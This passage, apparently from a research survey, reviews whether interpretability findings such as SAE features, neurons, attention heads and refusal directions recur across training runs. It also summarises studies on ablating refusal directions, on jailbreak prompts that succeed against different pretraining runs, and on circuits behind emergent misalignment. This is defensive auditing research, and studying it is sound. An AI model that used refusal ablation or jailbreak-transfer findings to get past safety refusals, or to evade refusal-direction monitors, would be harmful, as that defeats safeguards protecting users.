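where $a$ and $b$ are the directions in the first and second SAE. An auditor who labelled the features one by one would end up with two unrelated lists, although both SAEs describe the same region of the model's activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features arise this way. They first measured how many dimensions each group of features occupies, using the effective rank:

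$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$th singular value of the matrix of feature directions, divided by the sum of all its singular values. Directions spread evenly over ten dimensions have an effective rank of 10, and the number falls if they bunch along a few of them. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, the unstable features had an effective rank of 59 to 65 per cent of the full dimension, compared with 80 to 81 per cent for equally large sets of stable features.

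The subspace of the unstable features did recur. Its leading dimensions in one SAE approximated the unstable features in another well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked about equally well on a different one.

A toy model whose true features were known showed that this mechanism can produce unstable features. The researchers created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds all recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the other SAEs. Still, the region these features spanned was more similar between seeds than expected by chance.

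Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model doesn't prove that real unstable features have the same cause. The real subspace is also far larger than a plane. Its effective rank works out at about 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, and a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65 per cent of the squared length of an average vector. Some overlap between SAEs is therefore inevitable, and two sets of axes for the whole residual stream would always span the same space.

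This is one case of a general problem with comparing large units. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) call one test of agreement stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. They show that studies of the same models can reach opposite conclusions because their tests differ in this way. Matching subspaces is an easier test than matching the individual features inside them, so a higher rate of recurrence doesn't by itself mean that an auditor has found a better unit. Locating a computation within a 450-dimensional region also reveals little about what the computation does.

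Auditors can still get more reproducible features by combining several SAE fits. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently seeded SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly tuned the result. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Predicting recurrence from a single fit takes less compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from one SAE predict which features recur with an AUROC of 0.869, so a randomly chosen stable feature would rank above a randomly chosen unstable one about 87 per cent of the time. Both methods improve the description of one model, but they don't show what would survive a new pretraining run.

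### Larger dictionaries add features that do not recur

Paulo and Belrose, who found that two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features in Pythia-160M, also checked whether training more SAEs would produce matches for the rest. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in a second SAE responded to fragments of foreign words.

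The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the most common features persist as SAEs grow. They fitted SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features to two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They compared SAEs that differed in size or in the data used to fit them, rather than only in seed.

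About 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs fitted to different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. In both tests, features active on more inputs were more likely to have a match.

They explain this with a theory in which a model's representations are sums of a few "atomic" features out of a very large stock. They prove that an SAE with $m$ features will recover atomic feature $i$ if it is common enough:

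$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, the sum is over all features outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. The proof assumes that such features exist, that the SAE allows the right number of them to be active at once, and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. On this account, common features recur because every good SAE must include them, while each fit captures different rare ones.

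The two explanations lead to different advice about dictionary size. If a feature fails to recur because it is rare, a larger dictionary should eventually capture it reliably, but if several sets of axes describe the region equally well, a larger dictionary may just add more ways to choose the axes. Neither explanation fits all the measurements by Gerasimov and colleagues. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 22 to 9 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. More training data didn't eliminate the instability either. In their main setup, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

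The share of unstable features also depends on the design of the SAE. On GPT-2, 9.8 per cent of features were unstable with TopK, which fixes the number of active features. Only 0.3 per cent were unstable with an older design that penalises activity instead, at a similar level of activity, but that design explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Since changing the SAE alone can make this much difference, there is reason to be careful with any claim that features in general do or don't recur.

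### Few neurons recur across pretraining runs

Work on neurons is more relevant to the original question because it compares separately trained models. In an early study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activation over 100 million tokens and correlated every pair of neurons from different runs. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in other runs that were consistently active on the same inputs. That would be roughly 370 to 1,840 of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small.

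Differences in numbering can't explain the low figure, because the comparison covered every pair of neurons. A rotation of the residual stream can't explain it either, because the matching change to the weights leaves each neuron's activation unchanged. However, a pairwise correlation would miss a function that one neuron computes in one run and several neurons compute together in another. The figure therefore measures how often single neurons recur, and the models may have more in common than those neurons.

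Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations and belonged to a few families. Gurnee and colleagues identified several roles from the neurons' weights. Some neurons switch off attention heads, some make the model more or less certain about the next token, and others raise or lower the probability of a set of tokens.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ablated such neurons in five GPT-2 small models and found significant effects on the models' predictions. So neurons can be both reproducible and important. This doesn't show that importance rises with reproducibility. That would require evidence that ablating an equal number of other neurons from the same layers does less damage. Even if each universal neuron matters more than average, the remaining 95 to 99 per cent could together have a larger effect on predictions. An auditor who carried over only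 a catalogue of universal neurons would start the next audit with most of the neurons unexplained.

### Some heads arise on schedule but in a different layer

Attention heads that attend to the previous token are a simple case in which researchers can separate whether a behavior recurs across training runs from where in the model it recurs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott followed such heads through nine pretraining runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott scored each head by the average attention weight that each token put on the one before it. The highest score in the model rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in every run. Curves of this highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size.

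Their positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) reports the same split for heads that help with ambiguous words, for example by attending from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". The head that did this most strongly was in layer 3 in about half of the nine runs and in layer 4 in the others.

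Layers 3 and 4 are the middle two of Pythia-14M's six layers, so shifts like these may explain a small part of the middle-layer dip that Bali and colleagues found with their same-layer score.

There is less evidence about how important these heads are. Trott measured only where heads attend, so heads with the same pattern might have different functions. Rivière and Trott tested for an effect using human ratings of how closely related a word's meanings are in two sentences. Disabling the attention of two candidate heads made Pythia-14M's representations less predictive of these ratings than disabling other heads in the same layer did. But they ran this test only on the main pretraining run, so we don't know whether the counterparts in the other nine runs matter as much. In Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads, the effect was about 30 times smaller, perhaps because other heads have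 overlapping functions.

### An algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out

Roles can move between heads even within one pretraining run. An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), followed circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. One of Pythia-160M's heads began to act as a name mover, a head that copies the right name to the output, after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" also lost its role, just as a head six layers later took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant.

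Tigges and colleagues then used the name-completion task, where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once, to test whether the underlying algorithm had changed. By the end of training, Pythia-160M solved the task in three steps. Early heads detected the repeated name, later heads used that signal to steer attention away from it, and a final group of heads copied the remaining name and lowered the probability of the repeated one.

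For each step, the researchers compared the effect of ablating the heads responsible with the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced the same part of the process. The first effect was generally more than 50 per cent of the second, and more than 70 per cent for the last step. This ratio did not shift dramatically as individual heads changed roles. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters used broadly the same algorithm, although some relied on a type of head that Pythia-160M's circuit lacked.

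This supports weak universality, the idea that models share algorithms but implement them with different parts. The evidence is only indirect for differences between seeds, because Tigges and colleagues compared checkpoints and model sizes, and models of different sizes differ in design as well as in pretraining run. They also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. The behaviours that worry auditors are likely to be more complex than completing a name.

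An audit should record what a head does and how to test for it, as well as its position, so that the auditor can search the next model for heads that pass the same test. A list of positions could go out of date even if the developer only continues training the same model.

### The evidence by unit

Only two studies, one by Bali and colleagues and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, directly compare how important a component is with whether it recurs across training runs. They differ in the kind of component they examine and in what the researchers retrained.

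| Unit | Source | What the researchers retrained | How much recurred | Importance as recurrence increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Bali and colleagues | The model: 50 runs of each small design, 5 of each GPT-2-sized one | In one 8-layer design, stability near 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5 | May have fallen in some deeper layers; weak evidence |
| Single SAE features | Gerasimov and colleagues | Only the SAE: 96 fits to one GPT-2 | About half in at least 95% of other SAEs; just under a tenth in at most 5% | Rose |
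| Single SAE features | Paulo and Belrose | Only the SAE | 42% between two SAEs on Pythia-160M; 30% on Llama 3 8B | Not measured |
| Single SAE features, by dictionary size | Peng and colleagues | Only the SAE, at different sizes | About 70% of directions at 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE | No direct comparison |
| Subspace of unstable SAE features | Gerasimov and colleagues | Only the SAE | Leading dimensions carried over well between SAEs | No comparison between subspaces |
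| Neurons | Gurnee and colleagues; Nandan and colleagues | The model: 5 runs | 1–5% of neurons in the study by Gurnee and colleagues | Universal neurons matter, but the direction is not established |
| Previous-token heads | *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* | The model: 9 runs at each of 4 sizes | Similar timing in every run; layer varied | Not measured |
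| Algorithm for completing names | Tigges and colleagues | Nothing: they compared checkpoints and model sizes | Main steps persisted while individual heads changed roles | Not compared across seeds |

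## Where does safety-relevant computation sit, and does a second training run put it in the same place?

An auditor can't tell from a head's effect on perplexity which parts of a model produce its safety behaviour, or whether the same parts would produce it after a second pretraining run. Researchers have studied the first question mostly through refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. There was almost no direct evidence on the second until October 2026, when *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal across 75 pretraining runs.

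### A refusal direction is a difference of averages

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a model on a set $H$ of harmful instructions and a set $S$ of harmless ones. They record the residual stream at one layer and one token position and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for instruction $x$. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit direction $\hat{r}$, and the projection $h(x)\cdot\hat{r}$ measures how strongly the activation points in that direction.

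*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction suppressed refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, so it influences refusal as well as tracking it.

However, a difference of averages reflects anything that separates the two sets of instructions, so a direction can recur in nearly every run and still mostly track something other than the intended property. Chang and colleagues estimated a second direction, meant to track whether a request is harmful, at the last token of each instruction. In 71 of their 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that token explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the projections, probably because 84 per cent of the harmful instructions ended in a word,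 compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones. In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3 to 5 per cent, and it is unknown what the direction tracked.

### Refusal involves more than one direction

Models refuse for many reasons, and different kinds of refusal have different directions in a model's activation space. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal.

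Yet adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it worded the refusals. Ablation distinguished the directions better. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of prompts that were unanswerable for other reasons. An auditor who only added directions could conclude that refusal had a single mechanism.

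Some of the distance between directions may come from the prompts' topics. Son, Kim and colleagues controlled for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) with 213 matched sets of four prompts. One prompt in each set asked for information the model couldn't have, such as a fact about an invented person, and another asked for something it shouldn't provide. The other two were answerable versions of these. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, which is higher than for most of the pairs that Joad and colleagues compared.

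A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy (chance is 50). Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and later layers specify the reason.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions in activation space, which together form a cone, can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful while complying with it, and a check of the refusal direction alone would miss that.

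The refusal direction also depends on the post-training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse: imitating good answers, imitating answers that first reason about safety, and learning to prefer good answers over bad ones. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training with reasoning produced the most distinctive direction.

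In Gemma-2-9B, the directions from plain imitation and preference training had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the post-training examples in their much smaller models, and the resulting directions had an average similarity of 0.947. The training method seems to affect the direction more than the example order does, although the two comparisons used different models and preference training also used a different set of prompts.

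### Safety heads and neurons

Several studies find that a small share of a model's components has a large effect on refusal. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes an earlier method that scores each attention head by how much the probability of refusing harmful prompts falls when that head alone is ablated. Few heads had a large effect. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to about 50 heads, and another in which 5 per cent of neurons accounted for over 90 per cent of the causal effect on safety.

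These studies looked within single models, so they don't show whether the same components would recur in a new pretraining run. Even within one pretraining run, post-training can change which components matter most. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and colleagues found that the most influential component after plain imitation was an attention head that worked against refusal, while after training with reasoning it was an MLP layer.

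Safety guards, separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe, also concentrate their attention in a small share of heads. *LongGuard* (2026) hid a short unsafe passage in long harmless documents and measured which heads attended to it. In six guard models, the top 5 per cent of heads accounted for 28 to 52 per cent of all attention to the passage. These heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. The measurement shows which heads attend to the passage but not what they do with the information, since heads with similar attention patterns can copy different things.

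### Fine-tunes of one base share some of the same heads

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers can use it to test whether separate fine-tunes of one base model produce an unsafe behaviour in the same place.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned model, they estimated a misalignment direction from the difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output from the fine-tuned model moved the original model in that direction.

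Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Three random picks of five from 368 heads would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. All the top heads were within six layers of the point where the effect was measured, which makes overlap more likely. But random picks from those six layers would still have only 0.01 heads in common on average.

The heads also affected behaviour. Restoring the original model's output in each fine-tuned model's top five heads reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 39 to 23 per cent for the medical model, from 51 to 13 for finance and from 42 to 11 for sports. Restoring random heads from the same layers instead gave rates of 34, 55 and 43 per cent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

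Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tunes. On fixed answers, the three heads from one fine-tune together recovered on average 0.59 to 1.19 times the effect of the target's own three, so as a group they seem to have a similar function as well as the same positions.

This is good evidence that fine-tunes can inherit the location of an unsafe behaviour from their base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning predict how misaligned its answers will be afterwards. But all the models in each comparison come from a single pretraining run, so the results don't show whether a new pretraining run would use matching heads.

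Even with a shared base, convergence depends on the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, revisited an earlier claim by Soligo and colleagues that models misaligned by different datasets develop very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They compared directions between pairs of fine-tunes that shared a base model:

| Base model | Training data for the two fine-tunes | Average cosine similarity |
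|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The directions usually had a similarity of about 0.8 when both datasets consisted of advice or ordinary chat, but changing only the format of the medical data lowered it to 0.46. In one test, ablating the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model made it more misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consist of advice, so the shared heads they found might not recur in a model misaligned by training on code.

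Emergent misalignment also differs from deception. A model can give openly harmful advice without trying to mislead anyone about its aims, so shared heads for emergent misalignment don't imply shared heads for deception.

### Most reported sites are in the middle layers or later

Bali and colleagues found the least stable attention heads between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through their 8- and 12-layer models. Many reported sites of safety behaviour fall in the same range, including those in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), which looked for safety-relevant SAE features in Gemma-2-2B.

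| Source | What the researchers located | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Closest agreement between knowledge and safety refusals, six models | Varies | 25–50% |
| Joad and colleagues | Refusal directions in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Gemma-2-9B | 12 and 16 of 32; 14 of 32; 20 of 42 | 38–50% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Three heads shared by misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B | 18 and 21 of 36 | 50–58% |
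| Chang and colleagues | Each model's own refusal direction, twelve 1B models | 9 to 11 of 16 | 56–69% |
| *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* | Clearest separation of safety-relevant features | 15 and 20 of 26 | 58–77% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Largest refusal direction relative to activations, two training methods, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | 22–27 of 32; 22–30 of 36 | 61–84% |
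| Nguyen and colleagues | Most influential component in Llama-3.1-8B, two training methods | 30 and 31 of 32 | 94–97% |

The overlap is a reason to check safety-relevant heads after retraining, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the search rules favour middle layers. Arditi and colleagues' standard method for choosing a refusal direction excludes the last fifth of the layers, and Haseeb and Tahir ranked only heads before layer 23 of 36. When Nguyen and colleagues measured causal effects at every layer, the effects peaked in the late layers of all three models.

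A direction can also be read at a later layer than the heads that produce it. The residual stream at layer 11 contains the output of every earlier layer, so a direction that is easy to read there could come from stable heads in layer 2. Finding out what recurs requires comparing pretraining runs.

### Two runs of the same data break on different prompts

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models with several pretraining runs for each data recipe (a text corpus with its own filtering and mixing). They took 25 recipes with three pretraining seeds each, which gave 75 base models of 1 billion parameters. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, producing 150 models.

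The researchers sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. An automated judge called WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates on all the prompts, and the researchers compared models by correlating their profiles.

Because 20 samples give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the raw correlation $r$ by the models' reliabilities, $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$, which measure how well each model's profile agrees with itself across repeated samples:

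$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

In an early set of twelve models, for example, copies of one pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930. With a typical reliability of 0.945 for both models, the corrected correlation is 0.930/0.945 ≈ 0.984.

The third column covers the tenth of prompts that one model in a pair most often failed to refuse. It gives the other model's non-refusal rate on those prompts divided by the first model's rate. The last column covers the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, and gives the share of them that the other model also failed to refuse at least that often.

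| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Relative rate on the worst tenth of prompts | Near-certain failures that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe and pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.931 | 60.9% |
| Neither data recipe nor run | 0.779 | 0.919 | 58.7% |

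A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The least similar copies of one run (0.966) were more alike than the most similar pair of separate runs (0.863).

Most of what a tester learns about one training run still applies to the next. A correlation of 0.811 is high, and on the prompts that worked best against one model, a model trained on the same data in another run failed only about 7 per cent less often.

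Part of that agreement exists because some requests and some jailbreak templates are harder than others for every model. Chang and colleagues estimated and removed these two effects for 1,212 prompts that combined 300 requests with 91 templates. The average correlation between separate runs then fell to about 0.42, while copies of one run remained far more alike. General knowledge about jailbreaks transfers well between runs, but which combinations of request and template succeed depends much more on the run.

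That affects which attacks work best. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on a second copy from the same run in 67 per cent of pairs, but in only 27 per cent when the second model came from another run on the same data. A model's profile can also identify its pretraining run. In all 75 tests, the profile was closest to that of the other copy from the same run, and 50 random prompts were enough to identify the run 98 per cent of the time.

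The data recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the post-training seed for 19 per cent. These rates measure how often a model fails, not which prompts it fails on. The margins of error are wide, and with a second judge the pretraining run accounted for more of the variation than the recipe, so this ranking is unreliable.

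### Reusing the seed does not reproduce the run

Reusing a pretraining seed doesn't necessarily produce the same model, even though the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues retrained one base model twice from its original seed. After safety training, the original and the two retrained versions had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 between different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 between copies of one run.

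Tiny differences in how graphics processors order their arithmetic are enough to cause this. In a separate test, runs with the same seed, code and settings already differed slightly after the first training step. By the end of a full retraining, the new weights were 94 per cent as far from the original ones as the weights of two runs with different seeds were from each other.

Pairs of models that shared only their starting weights or only their data order had a correlation of 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model retrained from the published seed has the same weaknesses as the original, only that a copy of the finished weights does.

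### The judge counts too many answers as failures

WildGuard often labels a refusal as a non-refusal. Two authors checked 383 answers from the main set of models and judged about 30 per cent to be non-refusals, while WildGuard labelled 55 per cent as non-refusals. Both figures are weighted to represent the full set. WildGuard missed very few real non-refusals. Correcting for the mislabelled refusals reduced the average non-refusal rate across the 150 models from 0.528 to 0.278.

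An error that affects all models equally would change the rates but not the correlations. Errors shared between copies of one run are a greater danger. The copies write nearly identical answers, so the judge may misjudge both in the same way and make them look more alike than they are.

To test this, two authors labelled 1,200 answers to 100 prompts from four models without knowing which model had written each one or what the judge had decided. By their labels, copies of one run correlated more closely than separate runs by 0.156, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.036 to 0.294. WildGuard gave 0.203 on the same answers. (These figures are not corrected for sampling noise, so they are not directly comparable with 0.173.)

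The human labels make it unlikely that the judge created the whole difference, but the size of the difference remains uncertain. The judge could have inflated it by as much as 0.157, which is as large as the estimate from the human labels. The labelling was also hard, and the two authors agreed only moderately before discussing their disagreements. One of them had also registered the study's prediction. Each author's labels alone still gave a positive difference (0.144 and 0.124).

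The result also held at other model sizes and with different safety data. On one recipe, the gap between copies and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Replacing the safety data left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.178 compared with 0.175. These models are far smaller than the ones companies deploy, and three sizes on one recipe are too few to predict what happens in a model a thousand times larger.

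### A rotation makes the refusal directions comparable

Chang and colleagues then examined the internals of twelve of the 1B models, which came from three pretraining runs of one recipe with four post-training seeds each. The refusal directions of models from the same pretraining run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. For models from different pretraining runs, the average was −0.021 and no pair was further from zero than 0.046, which is about what random directions would give.

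This doesn't show that the runs refuse in different ways, because independent runs have no reason to share a coordinate system. To compare their directions, the researchers first had to estimate the rotation between the runs, using a method called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. It takes the activations of both models on the same prompts and looks for the rotation that brings one set as close as possible to the other. (Strictly, the method also allows reflections.)

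Suppose that, in two dimensions, run A represents two harmful prompts as (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two harmless ones as (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so its refusal direction is (1, 0). Run B has the same representations, rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Its harmful prompts are at (−1, 2) and (1, 2), its harmless ones are at (−1, −2) and (1, −2), and its refusal direction is (0, 1). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0, although the runs compute the same thing.

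Now put the four vectors from run A in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the matching vectors from run B in $Y$. Procrustes alignment finds

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y \rVert^2 = UV^\top, \quad \text{where } X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The second part is a standard decomposition of $X^\top Y$, which works out here as

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 16 \\ -4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

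Multiplying run A's direction by $R$ gives $(1, 0)R = (0, 1)$, which is exactly run B's direction.

The condition $R^\top R = I$ means that the map can rotate the space but must keep all lengths and angles, so it fits well only if the two sets of activations already have nearly the same shape. A more flexible map could build a refusal direction for run B out of unrelated directions in run A. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) shows mathematically that if two models that turn texts into vectors assign roughly the same dot products to pairs of inputs, some rotation must align them closely.

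To test whether the rotated direction still worked, Chang and colleagues compared the effect of ablating it with the effect of ablating the model's own direction:

$$T = \frac{V_{\text{other}} - V_0}{V_{\text{own}} - V_0}$$

Here $V_0$ is the normal non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests, and the other two are the rates under each ablation. A score of 1 means the other run's direction had as much effect as the model's own, and 0 means it had no effect.

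| Direction tested | Average effect relative to the model's own |
|---|---|
| From another copy of the same run, without rotation | 1.007 |
| From another run, without rotation | 0.003 |
| From another run, after rotation | 0.903 |
| From another run, after a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts | 0.043 |

Before the experiment, the researchers set a criterion: a score of at least 0.5 that was also at least 0.3 higher than the score with the mismatched rotation. Eleven of the twelve models met it, and the twelfth scored 0.427. So a refusal direction carries over from one run to another, but only after alignment. The twelve tests are not fully independent, because they come from only three pretraining runs.

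Two results also give reason to doubt that the rotated direction is the same as the target's own. First, about half of the data used to fit the rotation came from chat-template tokens, the fixed markers that surround every user's message. Without them, the rotated direction's similarity to the target's own fell from above 0.9 to between 0.12 and 0.30 for the models from one of the runs. Second, similarity didn't predict the size of the effect. Some rotated directions with a similarity of only about 0.5 worked as well as the target's own, while others above 0.9 had only 0.59 to 0.79 times its effect. Chang and colleagues conclude that the direction transfers but is "not shown to be the target's own".

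Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared transformers with state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. They trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from a transformer's activations, then applied it to a state-space model after a rotation. On a category of prompts left out of training, it had an AUROC of 0.75 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.78 for a classifier trained on the state-space model itself. In a separate test, a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts gave 0.33.

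Since these models share no attention heads, the result suggests that similar training can produce similar representations of harm from very different components. Even when models share a direction for harm, the components that write to it may be specific to each model.

### The direction accounts for about half of the difference

Refusal directions carry over well between runs, yet separate runs fail on different prompts. One possible explanation is that both runs have a matching direction but activate it to different degrees on a given prompt. Chang and colleagues first tested this by correlating, for each pair of runs, the difference in projection on each prompt with the difference in non-refusal rate. At layer 13 of 16, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.575, and as expected, the model with the stronger projection on a prompt usually refused it more often. At layer 11, the magnitude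 was only 0.306.

They followed this with an intervention. On each prompt, they changed the strength of a model's own refusal direction at layer 13 to match the strength in another run, leaving its average almost unchanged. They then measured how far the edited model's profile had moved towards the other run's:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, C) - r(M, O)}$$

$M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the edited model, $O$ is the model from the other run, and $C$ is a second copy of $M$'s own run. If the edit raises the correlation with the other run from 0.82 to 0.90, and copies of one run correlate at 0.98, the closure is (0.90 − 0.82)/(0.98 − 0.82) = 0.08/0.16 = 0.5.

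Average closure over 12 pairings of models was 0.492, ranging from 0.395 to 0.622. Replacing one number per prompt with the other run's value therefore closes about half of the difference between the runs. Assigning those values to the wrong prompts pushed the two profiles further apart, so the result depends on matching each prompt. The other half of the difference must come from something else, such as other directions or computation in other layers. The intervention used only one data recipe, whereas the correlations came from 24 others.

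### Recurring in kind and recurring in detail

A mechanism recurs in kind if separate runs develop something that plays the same role and that an auditor can find by the same method. It recurs in its coordinates if the same vector or head number works in both runs, and in its detailed behaviour if it responds to the same inputs in the same way. Refusal recurred in kind in all the runs that Chang and colleagues examined closely, but its coordinates differed and its detailed behaviour recurred only in part.

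This fits weak universality. It also means different parts of an audit go out of date at different rates. After a new pretraining run, an auditor can probably keep the method for finding a refusal direction, but has to estimate the direction again or fit a rotation that maps the old direction to the new model and test the result. A monitor that uses the old direction without either step would be useless. The list of prompts that got past the old model's refusals is still a good starting point, but the auditor should run them again and search for new ones, because the most effective attack may have changed.

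Much more carries over to a new fine-tune of the same base model, as long as the training method stays similar. Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the post-training examples in their main comparison, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the method moved both the refusal directions and the components behind them.

None of this settles whether the most important safety heads are the least reproducible. Chang and colleagues compared directions and behaviour but not individual heads or neurons. Two runs might produce refusal with well-matched heads that respond slightly differently to each prompt, or with heads that have no counterparts in the other run. Researchers could test this directly on the models Chang and colleagues released. They could measure each head's effect on refusal in several pretraining runs of one recipe, then check whether the heads with the largest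 effects have close matches in the other runs.

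## What can automated circuit discovery establish about one model?

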